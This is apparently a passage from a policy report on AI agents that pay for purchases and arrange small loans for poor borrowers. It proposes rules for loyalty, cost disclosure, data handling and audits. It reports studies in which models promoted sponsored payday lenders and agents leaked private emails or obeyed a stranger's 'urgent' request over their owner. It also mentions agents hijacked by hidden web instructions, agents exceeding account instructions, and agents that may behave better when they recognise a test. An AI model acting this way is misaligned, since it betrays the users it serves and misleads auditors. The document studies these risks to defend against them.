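OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. It works with OpenAI's AI agents, called "dots", and is open to US subscribers to the paid ChatGPT Pro plan who are at least 18 and have an eligible US card. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) describes how it works. The user reviews the items, total and card, then approves the purchase with a check such as a fingerprint or face scan. The card network issues a token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card details.

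This is more cautious than what Visa described five months earlier. In *Visa plugs its payment network into ChatGPT* (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026), a Visa executive gives the example of a customer who asks for wireless headphones under $150, which the chatbot then finds and buys. Visa promised protections such as spending limits, approved merchants and required approval steps. OpenAI still expects users to hand over whole purchases eventually, within limits on spending, product categories or time.

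Requiring the user to approve every purchase prevents many mistakes, but it makes an agent much less useful to busy people. Approval would do little for a borrower who forgets a repayment, unless the agent also reminds her in time. A fingerprint proves only that the phone's owner was there, and the factory workers in Lahore often relied on someone else to set up their apps.

Visa controls which agents can use its network. Its developer guide, Visa Intelligent Commerce, requires companies to register their agents and obtain the consumer's approval for purchase instructions. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* reports that Visa vets agents for trust and reliability before approving them. A related Visa protocol, released in October 2025, helps shops distinguish approved agents from other automated traffic and see which consumer an agent represents. PayPal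 explains that AP2's payment mandate similarly shows card issuers whether an agent took part and whether the user was present.

OpenAI and the payments company Stripe developed the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which lets an agent use a shop's existing checkout. The shop remains the legal seller, handles the order, and can refuse a particular agent or transaction. Some businesses refuse agents altogether. United Airlines said it would block agents from booking tickets, and Amazon stops them from buying on its site. If some lenders did the same, a borrower's agent could compare loans only from lenders that accept agents, and might miss cheaper ones.

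Visa's scheme has also reached Europe. TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed*, a newsletter from a technology vendor, lists more than 30 European card issuers, including Barclays, ING and Revolut, whose customers can use agents to buy from merchants such as lastminute.com. Mastercard has announced agents that buy services for businesses, such as advertising for a coffee shop.

### Who pays the agent's maker

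OpenAI's earlier service, Instant Checkout, charged merchants 4% of each sale. Ortutay and Sweet report that it was prone to errors and that, because of the fee, few merchants adopted it. OpenAI closed it in March 2026, months after its launch.

OpenAI takes no cut of ChatGPT Wallet purchases "for now", according to a CNBC report cited by Constantin. Its direct income from the wallet's users therefore comes from their subscriptions, which gives it less reason to steer them towards expensive goods. That arrangement could change, and Visa and OpenAI haven't disclosed the financial terms of their partnership. When OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which no longer exists, it said its product results were unsponsored and didn't favour items users could buy through the service, as Payments Dive reported.

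An agent would have a serious conflict of interest if its maker earned the same 4% on loans. The maker would earn KSh 200 on the trader's KSh 5,000 loan, but KSh 320 if the agent persuaded her to borrow KSh 8,000 instead. Even the KSh 200 is more than half of the lender's KSh 375 fee, so the lender would probably raise its fee to cover the commission.

A subscription avoids this problem but excludes people who can't afford one. ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users and nearly 100 million paying ones, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). So only about 8% pay for any plan, and fewer pay for the Pro plan that includes the wallet. An agent for people who borrow KSh 5,000 at a time would need another source of income, and commissions from lenders are an obvious one.

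### Whether the schemes reach mobile money

Visa's scheme accepts only credit, debit and prepaid cards that it can replace with tokens, and ChatGPT Wallet accepts only US cards, so neither accepts an M-Pesa account. An agent might still be able to pay from M-Pesa through the linked virtual card that Safaricom and Visa have offered since 2022, if Visa accepts that card for agent payments. But this would help more with online shopping than with repaying a loan, because Kenyan borrowers usually repay lenders directly through M-Pesa.

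AP2 is more flexible because it doesn't depend on a particular kind of payment. Its examples include card payments and UPI, India's system for instant payments between bank accounts. Developers can define new types, so someone could add M-Pesa. Safaricom, or a company working with it, would then have to check each mandate before releasing the money. An example in the specification doesn't prove that a working service exists, even for UPI.

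None of the makers' documents reports a field study of agents serving poor users. The experiments in the previous section tested agents in simulations or among an AI company's staff, and ChatGPT Wallet began with paying subscribers in the United States. Nobody therefore has a good basis yet for estimating how often an agent would save a Kenyan borrower money or get her into more debt.

### Lending and collecting

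Lenders can use AI agents without waiting for any of these schemes. A lender's agent doesn't need the borrower's permission to spend her money, because the lender already controls the loan offer and can often collect through automatic recovery. It needs only a phone line or a messaging account to negotiate with her.

The Chinese online lender described in the previous section was already using scripted AI callers to collect debts in 2021. A current language model could respond much more flexibly but wouldn't necessarily be better at getting people to pay.

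It is unclear how many lenders in Kenya, India or Nigeria now let AI agents sell loans, negotiate repayment plans or collect debts. A borrower might not be able to tell that a caller is software, especially if the lender doesn't disclose it. Kenya's ban on unsolicited calls to a borrower's contacts applies to the lender's conduct, so it should also cover calls by an AI agent.

Lenders may well have capable agents before their borrowers do, and the bargaining simulations suggest that this would cost borrowers money.

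### Banks against outside agents

Many agents use a simpler method than AP2 and log in to a bank account with the customer's password. The bank then can't easily tell the agent from the customer, and the agent can usually do anything the customer can. This resembles a loan app that asks for a whole contact list to check one reference.

JPMorgan, Bank of America, Citi, Wells Fargo, Morgan Stanley and the broker Charles Schwab had all restricted outside agents since mid-October 2026, according to *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* (Beliūnas, 2026). Schwab's chief executive confirmed the firm's policy, according to *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts* (Cohen, 2026). The news site Axios reported that some agents in customers' accounts had gone beyond their instructions. Reuters couldn't immediately verify this, according to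 *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (EconoTimes, 2026), so the Axios report is weak evidence of how often agents misuse accounts.

Banks have a good security reason to stop customers from sharing passwords, but they also have a commercial interest in keeping competitors out. Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, notes that several of the largest US banks tightened their terms while building their own AI assistants. A bank's assistant might be safer than an outside agent, but it would work for a company that earns money from its customers' loans and overdrafts.

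### Who bears the loss

If an agent pays by card, the usual card protections apply. OpenAI says ChatGPT Wallet purchases keep these protections for eligible disputes, such as a defective item. A purchase is harder to dispute when the shop delivered what the agent ordered but the user wanted something else. TinyFish reports that Visa's rules require cardholders to acknowledge responsibility for agent purchases, and that public dispute guides have no category specific to agents.

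AP2's mandates and receipts provide evidence for payment disputes. An investigator can compare them to check what the user approved, what the shop offered and what the agent bought. This would help a user whose agent had gone outside the limits she set. But if the agent made a bad purchase within those limits, the records would show that she had authorised it. The specification leaves others to decide how disputes are resolved and how long the records must be kept.

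Customers who share their bank passwords are in a weaker position. Wells Fargo's new terms, in force since 24 November, treat an agent's transactions as "initiated and authorized directly by you". *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the terms cover about 70 million digital banking customers and make them solely responsible for monitoring the agent. Citi's terms make customers liable even if someone hacks the agent, according to a Korean news report, *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026).

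US law limits what a bank can put in these terms. Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, caps a customer's loss from an unauthorised transfer if she reports it in time, and the underlying law doesn't let her waive that protection. But if she gave someone her login, that person's transfers generally don't count as unauthorised unless she had already told the bank to stop accepting them.

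The rule was written for people and organisations, so it is unclear how it applies to an AI agent. A bank could argue that giving an agent a password is the same as giving a friend the password, so the customer would bear the loss even if the agent ignored her instructions. She has a stronger case if a thief steals the password from the agent, because she never gave it to the thief. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect agent payments to test the limits of consumer protection law and perhaps lead to lawsuits.

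Under UK and EU payment law, a customer's right to a refund also depends on whether she consented to the payment. If she didn't, the bank normally has to refund her, apart from a small amount she may have to bear. She can lose this protection through gross negligence, and a bank might argue that sharing a password with an agent counts. If the agent stayed within limits she had approved, the bank could say she had consented, even if the purchase was a poor one. It isn't clear under either set of rules what happens when an agent misunderstands a vague instruction.

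Kenyan law leaves similar doubts. M-Pesa customers authorise payments with a PIN, so if an agent used the trader's PIN, Safaricom would see an ordinary payment. She would then have to show, perhaps with records held by the agent's maker, that the agent had gone beyond her instructions. Few people would try to do this over a loss of a few hundred shillings.

Regulators have only begun to respond. Beliūnas writes that US regulators supported the banks' decision to block agents. In December 2026, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* reported that the state was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses to customers. A regulator can accept a bank blocking agents and still object to it making customers bear losses from agents that get in. However, if California restricted the new terms, banks would have more reason to block outside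 agents completely, and customers might be left with only the bank's own assistant.

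## How an agent handling a vulnerable person's money should behave

Even a payment mandate that prevents overspending can't stop an agent from finding its user a bad loan. The history of digital lending supports seven rules for a borrower's agent. Most are inferences, because researchers have tested AI on shopping, payments and advice but apparently not on arranging real loans for poor borrowers. The case is strongest for refusing payment from lenders and leaving the borrower's contacts alone, and weakest for making her wait before she borrows.

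| Rule for the agent | Inferred from lending | Tested on AI | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve only the user and take no commission from lenders | Lenders profited from fees that borrowers didn't know about | Most models promoted payday lenders when the operator asked | Strong |
| State the full cost in money, on time and late, and reject offers with unknown late terms | A lender in Malawi charged five times its published late fee | Some agents paid more than the listed price | Strong for stating costs, moderate for rejecting offers |
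| Pause before borrowing | A delay reduced default at one Mexican lender | No test | Weak |
| Share the least data needed, and never the contact list | Lenders used contact lists for debt shaming | Agents gave away private facts under pressure | Strong |
| Never contact or pressure third parties | Borrowers lost jobs and friends | A Chinese lender's AI callers did this, but no test covers borrowers' agents | Strong |
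| Get fresh consent before borrowing to repay a loan or spending money for essentials | Borrowers took new loans to pay old ones and cut back on food | Some models recommended purchases the user couldn't afford | Moderate |
| Explain and log each decision | Researchers found Malawi's real late fee only in loan records | Some agents paid twice for the same item | Moderate |

For now, the rules about advice matter more than the rules about payments. *From Information to Delegation* (2026) found that people asked AI to act for them in only 0.3% of American and 0.1% of Indian exchanges about finance. They mostly wanted information or help with a decision.

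### Loyalty and commissions

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how ten models responded to a customer in serious financial trouble. The operator had told the models to promote well-known payday lenders, which make short-term, expensive loans, when "doing so is necessary for the user's benefit". Nine of the ten recommended the lenders at least 60% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did, so the instruction didn't make the recommendation inevitable.

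*Just Ask for a Table* repeated the test with other models. Ten open-source models promoted a payday lender in 958 of 1,000 trials, and two older OpenAI models did so in all 200 of theirs. These counts include every reply that mentioned such a lender, including any that warned against it. The researchers estimated that warnings made up less than 2% of the total, but they had read only 30 replies, too few for such a precise estimate. Their best defence against sponsored flights was to ask for a neutral comparison table first, but they didn't test this on loans.

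These experiments tested the effect of an instruction to favour a sponsor rather than the effect of a commission, which gives the company a reason to write that instruction. In the replication, raising a booking site's commission on flights from 1% to 20% changed GPT-3.5's rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points. A low cap on commissions might therefore achieve little if the company still told its agent to favour a sponsor.

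Telling the agent to be loyal isn't enough either. When Wu and colleagues instructed models to recommend flights only in the customer's interest, many improved, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the expensive sponsored flight more than 90% of the time.

The law already has rules for people who act on someone else's behalf, such as brokers and lawyers. The American rules, summarised by Cheong, Hua and colleagues in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, require undivided loyalty and forbid secret commissions. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) adds that loyalty requires more than helpfulness. An agent can find its user a suitable product and still be disloyal if a conflict of interest influenced the choice. However, *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) points out that a conversational AI currently has no fiduciary (legal) duty to put its user's interests first.

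Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, would place the duty on the company that controls the AI. The company would have to eliminate a conflict of interest or, if it couldn't, neutralise it, for example by separating the staff who design the advice from those responsible for revenue. If neither was possible, it would have to stop the activity. The company could breach the duty without causing harm, just as a trustee does wrong by putting a client's money into her own venture even if the venture succeeds.

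For loans, this argument leads to a ban on commissions, because a company can refuse to accept them. Disclosing them would be a poor substitute. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, note that disclosure works only for people who have the time, attention and skill to evaluate it, and who have another option. A borrower who needs money by evening may have none of these.

However, Lange bases the duty on reliance that builds up over repeated use, so it may not cover someone who downloads an agent for a single urgent loan, even though that person is at least as exposed as a regular user.

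Cheong and colleagues doubt that AI agents can meet such duties at all. The firm that trains the model, the firm that builds the agent and the user all shape the agent's behavior, so it's unclear whom it acts for. Outsiders can also hijack it with instructions hidden in a web page. And liability can't deter software that has no money or reputation to lose.

These are good reasons not to treat loyalty as a quality that a model either has or lacks, but they are weaker objections to a rule that outsiders can check. An auditor can look for payments from lenders in the company's accounts, which is easier than proving that an agent is loyal.

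In an older dispute, some scholars proposed making companies such as Facebook "information fiduciaries" with duties to their users, and Lina Khan and David Pozen objected. Piety, in *Radical Skepticism About Information Fiduciaries*, agrees with their complaint that supporters haven't explained how a company could reconcile these duties with those it owes its shareholders. Lange reports that Khan and Pozen also worried that the fiduciary label would displace stronger regulation. Marks writes in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that the proposal never took hold in law, but doesn't blame fiduciary thinking for that.

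The shareholder objection is convincing when a company makes its money from advertising or commissions. It is weaker when the borrower or a public body pays for the agent, because the company then has less to gain from a bad recommendation. A ban on commissions changes the company's incentives instead of relying on the company to resist them.

The main practical objection is that poor users can't afford a subscription. A small fixed charge per comparison, the same whether or not the user borrows, would avoid most of the conflict of interest. If nobody will fund such a service, one funded by commissions could still be better than searching alone. But it should introduce itself as a sales agent, because it doesn't work for the borrower.

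### Stating the full cost

The agent should first give the total repayment in shillings, the due date, and the total owed if the borrower pays late. An annual rate can follow. If the borrower has difficulty reading, the agent should say all this aloud in the borrower's own language. Among workers in the Lahore study by Pervez and colleagues who said how they wanted apps to inform them, the most common requests were for a voice explanation or a short summary in Urdu. Two lawyers checked ten of the study's AI-written privacy summaries and found no invented practices, though two summaries needed minor corrections. Nobody has run the same check on spoken loan terms.

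Agents can also fail to notice that a price has changed. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) gave 12 current models small budgets to buy data from simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. When a seller quoted more than its listed price, agents fell for it in 60 of 343 encounters. But three of the models (Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon) made no payment or budget errors, and each failed only one of the 80 payment tasks. The purchases were tiny, and the researchers' company runs the service they used to access the models. Still, the results show that current agents can check prices reliably, although many don't.

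A price check wouldn't have caught the late fee in Malawi, because the published terms were wrong. An agent should therefore save the terms it relied on and compare them with what the lender later charges. A company whose agents serve many borrowers could pool these comparisons, without the borrowers' names, and warn future customers.

The rule that an agent should explain costs is meant to help the user choose, and sometimes the informed choice is to borrow. The rule therefore still makes sense even though explaining costs doesn't reduce borrowing, and slightly increased it in Malawi.

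### Two offers for KSh 5,000

Suppose the market trader asks her agent to find her a KSh 5,000 loan by evening. Lender A charges 10%, plus 12.5% if she pays late. Lender B charges 15% whether she pays on time or late.

| Offer | Cost if on time | Cost if late |
|---|---|---|
| A | KSh 500 | KSh 1,125 |
| B | KSh 750 | KSh 750 |

If p is her chance of paying on time, A costs an average of 500p + 1,125(1 − p), or 1,125 − 625p. This equals B's cost of 750 when p is 0.6, so A is cheaper on average only if her chance of paying on time is above 60%. In Malawi, borrowers repaid only 38% of loans fully on time. At that rate, A would cost about KSh 888, or KSh 138 more than B.

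The agent first needs a rough idea of p. It could ask when she expects to have the money and what other bills are due that week. Then it could ask in how many of ten similar months she would have KSh 5,500 to spare on the due date. People are often too optimistic, so if she lets the agent see her repayment record, it should point out any mismatch between the record and her estimate. It should also ask whether she needs the whole KSh 5,000.

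Say she answers "about five" and does need the full amount. The agent might tell her, "With A, you repay 5,500 if you're on time or 6,125 if you're late. With B, you repay 5,750 either way. If you're right that you'd be late about half the time, B should cost you slightly less. You can also skip the loan and pay no fee, but then you may not have stock tomorrow."

The average costs differ by only KSh 62.50, so the agent shouldn't present B as the obvious answer. B also has the advantage of a certain cost. If an unexpected KSh 375 would force her to skip meals, she might reasonably choose B even with a 70% chance of paying on time, when A would be KSh 62.50 cheaper on average. The calculation also assumes that she eventually repays and that B has no other penalties, such as a report to a credit bureau.

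If lender C advertises a 5% fee but won't state its late charge, the agent should reject the offer. With a 50% chance that she pays on time, C would be cheaper than B on average only if its late charge were under KSh 1,000, which the agent can't check. If B offers KSh 8,000 instead, the agent should turn down the extra money, because it would raise her fee from KSh 750 to KSh 1,200. The agent should also refuse to share her contact list or tell either lender that she needs the money tonight.

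The best choice may depend on what the agent can do after she borrows. Suppose she lets it repay the loan on the due date, and this raises her chance of paying on time from 50% to 70%. Offer A then costs KSh 687.50 on average and becomes the cheaper one. Automatic repayment would help if she tends to forget, but not if her account is empty.

An agent can also cost more than it saves. KSh 62.50 is about 48 US cents. In the research tasks that Chen and colleagues set alongside their payment tasks, Claude Fable 5.2 used about $2.20 of computing per question, while GPT-6 Luna used 1.5 cents but made far more mistakes. Comparing two loans is much simpler than those tasks, and ordinary code can do the arithmetic. But a service for small borrowers can't use the most expensive model for everything.

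### Pausing before borrowing

The evidence for a pause comes from the Mexican lender whose unplanned delays reduced default. For every 100 borrowers who waited, about six more repaid than would have without the delay. But all 100 had to wait, and Burlando and colleagues call the delay's effect on their welfare ambiguous.

An agent's pause would also differ from the delays in the Mexican study. Those borrowers had already agreed to the loan and couldn't easily skip the wait. People who borrow on impulse may be the first to skip an optional pause. The benefit also came mainly from overnight waits, so the study doesn't support a ten-second countdown on a screen.

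A reminder before the due date may do as much good as making the borrower wait for the loan. Burlando and colleagues cite an experiment published in 2015 by Karlan and others, in which text reminders cut the number of loans still unpaid after 30 days by 27%. The agent should send reminders to every borrower. Before any loan, it should ask whether the user can wait until morning for the money and, if so, suggest waiting. The user should be able to say no without giving a reason.

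### Personal data and other people

A lender needs to know who the applicant is and how likely she is to repay, but not how desperate she is. It needs her contacts only if it plans to involve them. The agent should send each lender only the information needed to make an offer, and should hold back identity documents until the user has chosen a loan.

Agents have leaked private facts in bargaining tests, and they can also leak whole files. Cheong and colleagues describe work by Shapira and others (2026) in which AI agents disclosed 124 emails, including bank details and medical records, after someone other than the owner called a request urgent. In another case, an agent recognised that it should ask its owner first but obeyed the stranger anyway. An agent that must never share the contact list is therefore safer if it can't read the list.

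A trader with no credit history might get a cheaper loan, or any loan, only by showing her mobile-money records, so she should be free to share them with one lender for a limited period. That freedom shouldn't extend to her contact list, because it holds other people's information and she can't consent for them. The phone-data study in South America also suggests that lenders don't need the list, since the study's models predicted repayment without using the identities of customers' contacts.

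An agent needs a separate rule to protect people other than its user, because loyalty to the user doesn't protect them. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) proposes that an agent should be loyal to its user except when its actions would break the law. This would still allow a lot of legal but unpleasant behaviour. The trader's agent could send her sister a request for money every morning, or hint to a customer who owes her KSh 300 that the neighbours might hear about it.

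Even under a complete ban on contacting people the trader knows, the agent can suggest borrowing from family and draft a message for her to send. That answers the best argument against the ban, that family is often the cheapest source of a loan. The trader should decide whether to send the message, because she knows whether her sister can spare the money and whether asking would embarrass them both. If a lender wants a guarantor, the trader should ask that person herself, and the agent should give the lender a name only after the person has agreed.

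The harm to third parties from debt shaming is well documented, but nobody seems to have tested whether a borrower's agent would pressure them.

### Loans to repay loans, and money for essentials

Many digital borrowers repay one loan with another, which can be sensible. Suppose the trader chose A after all, owes KSh 5,500 tonight, and has nothing in her account. Paying late would cost her another KSh 625. A new loan of KSh 5,500 for a month at 7.5% would cost KSh 412.50, so she would save KSh 212.50 if she repaid it on time.

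The danger is that she may keep renewing that loan. If she did so every month for a year, she would pay KSh 4,950 in fees and still owe KSh 5,500. Each renewal could look cheaper than paying late, so an agent that compared only the immediate options might recommend all twelve.

The agent shouldn't take out a new loan to repay an old one unless the borrower consents to that particular loan. A general permission from months ago isn't enough. When it asks for consent, the agent should state the new fee and the total the borrower has already paid in fees on the same debt. It should also suggest asking the first lender for more time.

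The same rule should cover money for rent, food or medicine. The user should decide what counts as essential, because an agent that guesses from her spending could mistake her son's asthma inhaler for an ordinary shop purchase. Setting money aside in a mobile-money account may not protect it, since some lenders automatically take repayments from these accounts. Before a loan falls due, the agent should warn her that the lender might take the rent money.

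The lending evidence for this rule is descriptive. It shows that people borrow to repay other loans and go without food, but not how they would have fared if something had stopped them. The evidence on AI is indirect. Wu and colleagues tested how models advised customers who couldn't afford either of two flights, and on average the models still recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight about 31% of the time.

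### Explaining and recording decisions

A record can prevent mistakes as well as help with complaints. In the payment benchmark, sellers sometimes asked agents to pay again for data they had already bought, and the agents paid in 52 of 108 encounters. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine repeat charges, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, from the same company, paid all nine. Chen and colleagues recommend checking receipts before paying, which would also protect a borrower if a lender or a fraudster demanded a repayment she had already made.

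*Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) argues that the need for evidence grows with an agent's authority. In its example, a lender's agent that summarises loan applications needs less explanation than one that can reject them. A borrower's agent that compares loans might need to log only the offers and their terms. If the agent also accepts a loan, the log should show what the user saw and approved. If it repays the loan, the log should include the receipt.

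An agent's explanation may not give the real reason for what it did. Cheong and colleagues argue that AI agents lack the insight into their own workings that the legal duty to disclose assumes. The log should therefore rely on facts that someone else can verify, such as the offers the agent found, the data it sent and any instructions from its maker. The explanation to the user can be one sentence, such as "I rejected C because it wouldn't tell me the late fee."

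A detailed log is also a risk, especially on a shared phone. A spouse could learn about a loan from it, or a future lender could see every time the user ran short of money. The user should be able to control who reads the log and to delete it, although deleting it could make a claim harder to prove in a later dispute.

### Hard cases

Suppose the trader's son needs treatment tonight and the clinic wants KSh 5,000 in advance. A pause could do far more harm than a fee. The M-Shwari study found that digital credit seems to help in such situations, and American research cited by Brailovskaya and colleagues found that payday loans softened the effects of natural disasters. The agent should skip the pause and take her word for the emergency. It should still tell her both repayment amounts, which takes only a few seconds.

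If the only available loan has unknown late-payment terms, the agent should tell the borrower so and let her accept it. The rule against accepting unknown terms protects her money, which matters less tonight than her son's health. But if the lender demands her contact list, the agent should refuse to share it. It could help her ask the clinic to accept part of the payment now. She could still install the app and share the list herself, and many people in her position would. The agent's refusal might then only delay the loan, which is a drawback of a rule without exceptions. But an exception would give lenders a reason to demand contacts whenever a borrower was desperate.

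Emergency exceptions are also open to abuse, as when agents gave away emails after an "urgent" request. The agent should accept a claim of emergency only from the user, never from a lender's message or web page.

Refusing to arrange a loan can make things worse if the user then goes to a worse lender. Suppose the loan would leave the user KSh 750 worse off overall, while one from an abusive app would leave her KSh 1,500 worse off. If all the other refused users went without a loan and lost nothing, refusing would help on average only if fewer than half of refused users turned to the app. Nobody has measured that share for AI agents. The American research that Brailovskaya and colleagues review is mixed. Zinman (2010) found that a cap on loan rates in Oregon had harmful effects, while Skiba and Tobacman (2019) found that payday loans caused bankruptcies.

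An agent should refuse particular actions but keep helping the user. If it won't apply to a lending app that takes the user's contacts, it should say why and show her the cheapest loan from a lender that doesn't. If there isn't one, it should tell her so and explain how to limit the app's access to her phone. It can still remind her to repay a loan that it advised against.

A user who has heard the full cost and one clear warning, and still wants the loan, should normally get it. In Malawi, 88% of people who finished the long call about the costs said they would use Kutchova the next time they needed cash quickly. The call had understated the late fee, but many of them also had few cheaper options. An agent that kept arguing would substitute its judgement for that of someone who knows her own life much better.

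A better way to protect people from decisions they expect to regret is to let them set limits in advance. Burlando and colleagues cite a study by Allcott, Kim, Taubinsky and Zinman (2021), in which American payday borrowers were willing to pay a significant premium to avoid borrowing again. In a quiet week, the trader might tell her agent never to borrow more than KSh 5,000, and to make her wait overnight before raising the limit. The agent would be enforcing her own decision. She would need a way to skip the wait in an emergency, which would weaken the protection. Researchers could test this fairly easily by offering such limits to some users at random and comparing their later debts with those of other users.

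It can be hard for an agent to recognise who is vulnerable, and standard advice can be harmful if the agent knows too little about the person. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) describes a model that suggested a savings account to a woman who earned $18,000 a year from irregular work, had no savings and owed $3,500 on credit cards. The savings account paid about 4% interest and the cards charged more than 20%, so every $1,000 she saved instead of repaying debt would have cost her at least $160 a year.

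But learning more about users means watching them more closely. Lange acknowledges that a company's duty to detect harm also gives it power over its users. Genasci Smith and colleagues warn that an agent with access to many kinds of data can infer financial distress that the user never mentioned. If the agent stored that inference, a lender would have good reason to want it. Models may also misuse such inferences. In Wu and colleagues' flight tests, most models recommended the sponsored flight more often to customers who seemed well off, but a few recommended it more often to those who seemed poor.

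It is simplest to apply the same rules to everyone, so that the agent doesn't have to decide who is vulnerable. A well-paid accountant would also be told about the late fee, which would take a few seconds. The agent would still need to ask about the loan, including when the money will come in, what else is due and whether the user has other debts. It should explain why it is asking, accept "I'd rather not say", and delete answers it no longer needs.

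The questions an agent asks can also steer people. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* argues that researchers should study a shopping agent's questions as well as its answers. An agent that begins with "How much would you like to borrow?" assumes the person will take out a loan, while "What do you need to pay for, and by when?" leaves room for a smaller loan or none.

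## Safeguards outside the agent

The rules in the previous section protect a borrower only if the company behind her agent follows them. Many lenders broke the rules that applied to them. About half of the approved loan apps in the LoanWatch audit broke a data rule, and one lender charged five times its published late fee. Borrowers therefore need protections that still work when an agent or its maker behaves badly. The evidence from lending most strongly supports spending limits that the payment provider enforces and a ban on commissions, because outsiders can check both from payment records. Registers and licences make a company easier to find, but they don't change how it makes money. Most of these safeguards are still proposals.

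### Banning the result as well as the data source

Google banned loan apps from reading contacts but not call logs, which can hold the same names. An AI agent has even more ways to reveal those names. For example, M-Pesa messages name the people who send a trader money, so an agent that reads them could tell a lender that the trader's sister sends her KSh 500 most Fridays. A list of banned permissions would not stop the agent from passing this on.

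A regulator could instead ban the result. For example, it could bar lenders from obtaining details of a borrower's relatives, friends or employer from her agent unless the person concerned had agreed to be a guarantor. The ban would apply whether the details came from her contact list, her payment messages or something she had mentioned a month earlier.

Such a ban is harder to enforce. Anyone can read an app's permissions in minutes, but someone has to examine a conversation to find a leak in it. Regulators should therefore keep the permission list as a quick first check and use the broader ban for whatever the list misses.

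Britain already regulates finance largely by results. Its Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for customers, and the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* reports that firms strongly prefer this approach to new rules for AI. In *The Mills Review*, a study for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Mills (2026) expects good outcomes to become harder to prove when an AI makes thousands of small decisions. A ban on sharing a relative's phone number is much narrower than a duty to deliver good outcomes, and much easier to test.

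### Testing what the agent does

An agent may protect a phone number in one conversation and reveal it in the next, whereas a permission check gives the same result every time. Auditors would therefore have to test the agent repeatedly. They could give it a simulated borrower and several simulated lenders, including one that hides its late fee and one that asks for the phone number of the borrower's sister. They could also run the same request with and without a commission for the agent's maker and compare the recommendations.

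Auditors need to run enough test conversations to catch rare leaks. If an agent reveals a relative's phone number in one conversation out of 1,000, a test of 300 conversations has a 74% chance of finding nothing (0.999³⁰⁰). Auditors need about 3,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one leak. If each conversation cost as much in computing as the research questions in the previous section (1.5 cents to $2.20), 3,000 would cost between $45 and $6,600.

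*Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026), a project commissioned by Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative, already sets out a way to test whether an agent honours the duties in its contract. Its scenarios cover loyalty, care, obedience, disclosure and legally required confirmations, and outsiders can rerun them. A version for small loans would also need scenarios with local languages, shared phones and borrowers who are already behind on a debt.

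The FCA offers firms a "sandbox" for AI experiments and live testing for nearly ready products, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). Mills wants the FCA to assess AI models itself instead of relying on companies' own assessments, but not certify them. Supervisors would use the results as guidance, but the results would not determine which agents may launch.

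A loan app changes when its developer releases a new version, but an agent's behaviour can also change when its maker switches models, edits its instructions or signs a deal with a lender, even though the app on the borrower's phone might look the same. Each of these changes should trigger a new test. Mills counts more than 20 new frontier models between late 2025 and July 2026, so an annual check would miss many changes.

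Auditors should run some tests undercover, because an agent that recognised a test might behave better than usual. The tests should also continue past registration, where the LoanWatch audit had to stop. Akanji and colleagues suggest working with regulators or building controlled test environments to cover the whole loan cycle. If a central bank issued test identities that lenders' systems accepted, auditors could find out what happens after a missed payment.

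### A register of versions

Kenya's public register lists companies but not their apps. Britain doesn't even have a register of companies that operate AI agents, and Mills warns that a firm receiving a loan application from an agent can't tell the agent from an impostor.

The main American proposal is Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, which he released as a draft in June. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that he has since introduced it as S. 5051. The details below come from the draft, so the current bill may differ. Large online platforms would have to provide interfaces that AI agents could use, and companies would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, before their agents could use them. The FTC could let companies register by vouching for themselves, and would have up to 180 days to evaluate each registration.

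This would be faster than Kenya's licensing, which left most applicants waiting, but it would repeat a weakness of Kenya's register. The draft registers companies, not versions of their agents, and a company could replace its model several times in 180 days. The penalty is also weaker than removal from the Play Store, because CyberScoop reports that the FTC could remove a company from the list but couldn't stop platforms from dealing with it.

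A digital fingerprint of a loan app's code is enough to identify the approved version. Most of an agent runs on its maker's servers, so its registry entry would have to record the model, the instructions, the tools it can use and the date of its last test. The maker could attach a version number to every loan application and keep old versions so that an investigator could rerun them. Outsiders would still need to inspect the servers occasionally to confirm that they were running the registered version.

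Genasci Smith and colleagues recommend short-lived digital credentials for particular tasks. A bank could use one to check who the user is, which company controls the agent and what the user has allowed it to do. The draft bill tells the US standards agency, NIST, to develop such credentials, but the researchers point out that the bill doesn't make companies use them as a condition of registration.

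Agents that only compare loans could start work as soon as they register. Agents that can accept loans should first have to get a licence and pass a test, because their mistakes create debts.

### The same rules for banks and newcomers

Kenya's 2022 regulations left out loans from banks and phone companies, which made up most of the market. Regulators could repeat this mistake with AI agents if they covered specialist loan finders but not a bank's assistant or a general chatbot. The rules should apply to anyone whose software recommends or arranges a loan.

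British financial law already applies according to what a company does, whatever kind of company it is. This leaves a gap, because a chatbot can influence a decision without clearly carrying out a regulated activity. Mills warns that referral deals and paid placement could become established in that gap before regulators respond. In November 2026 the FCA updated its guidance for companies whose agents may be offering regulated financial services, according to PYMNTS's *FCA Warns Companies Against Unregulated Agentic Activity* (2026).

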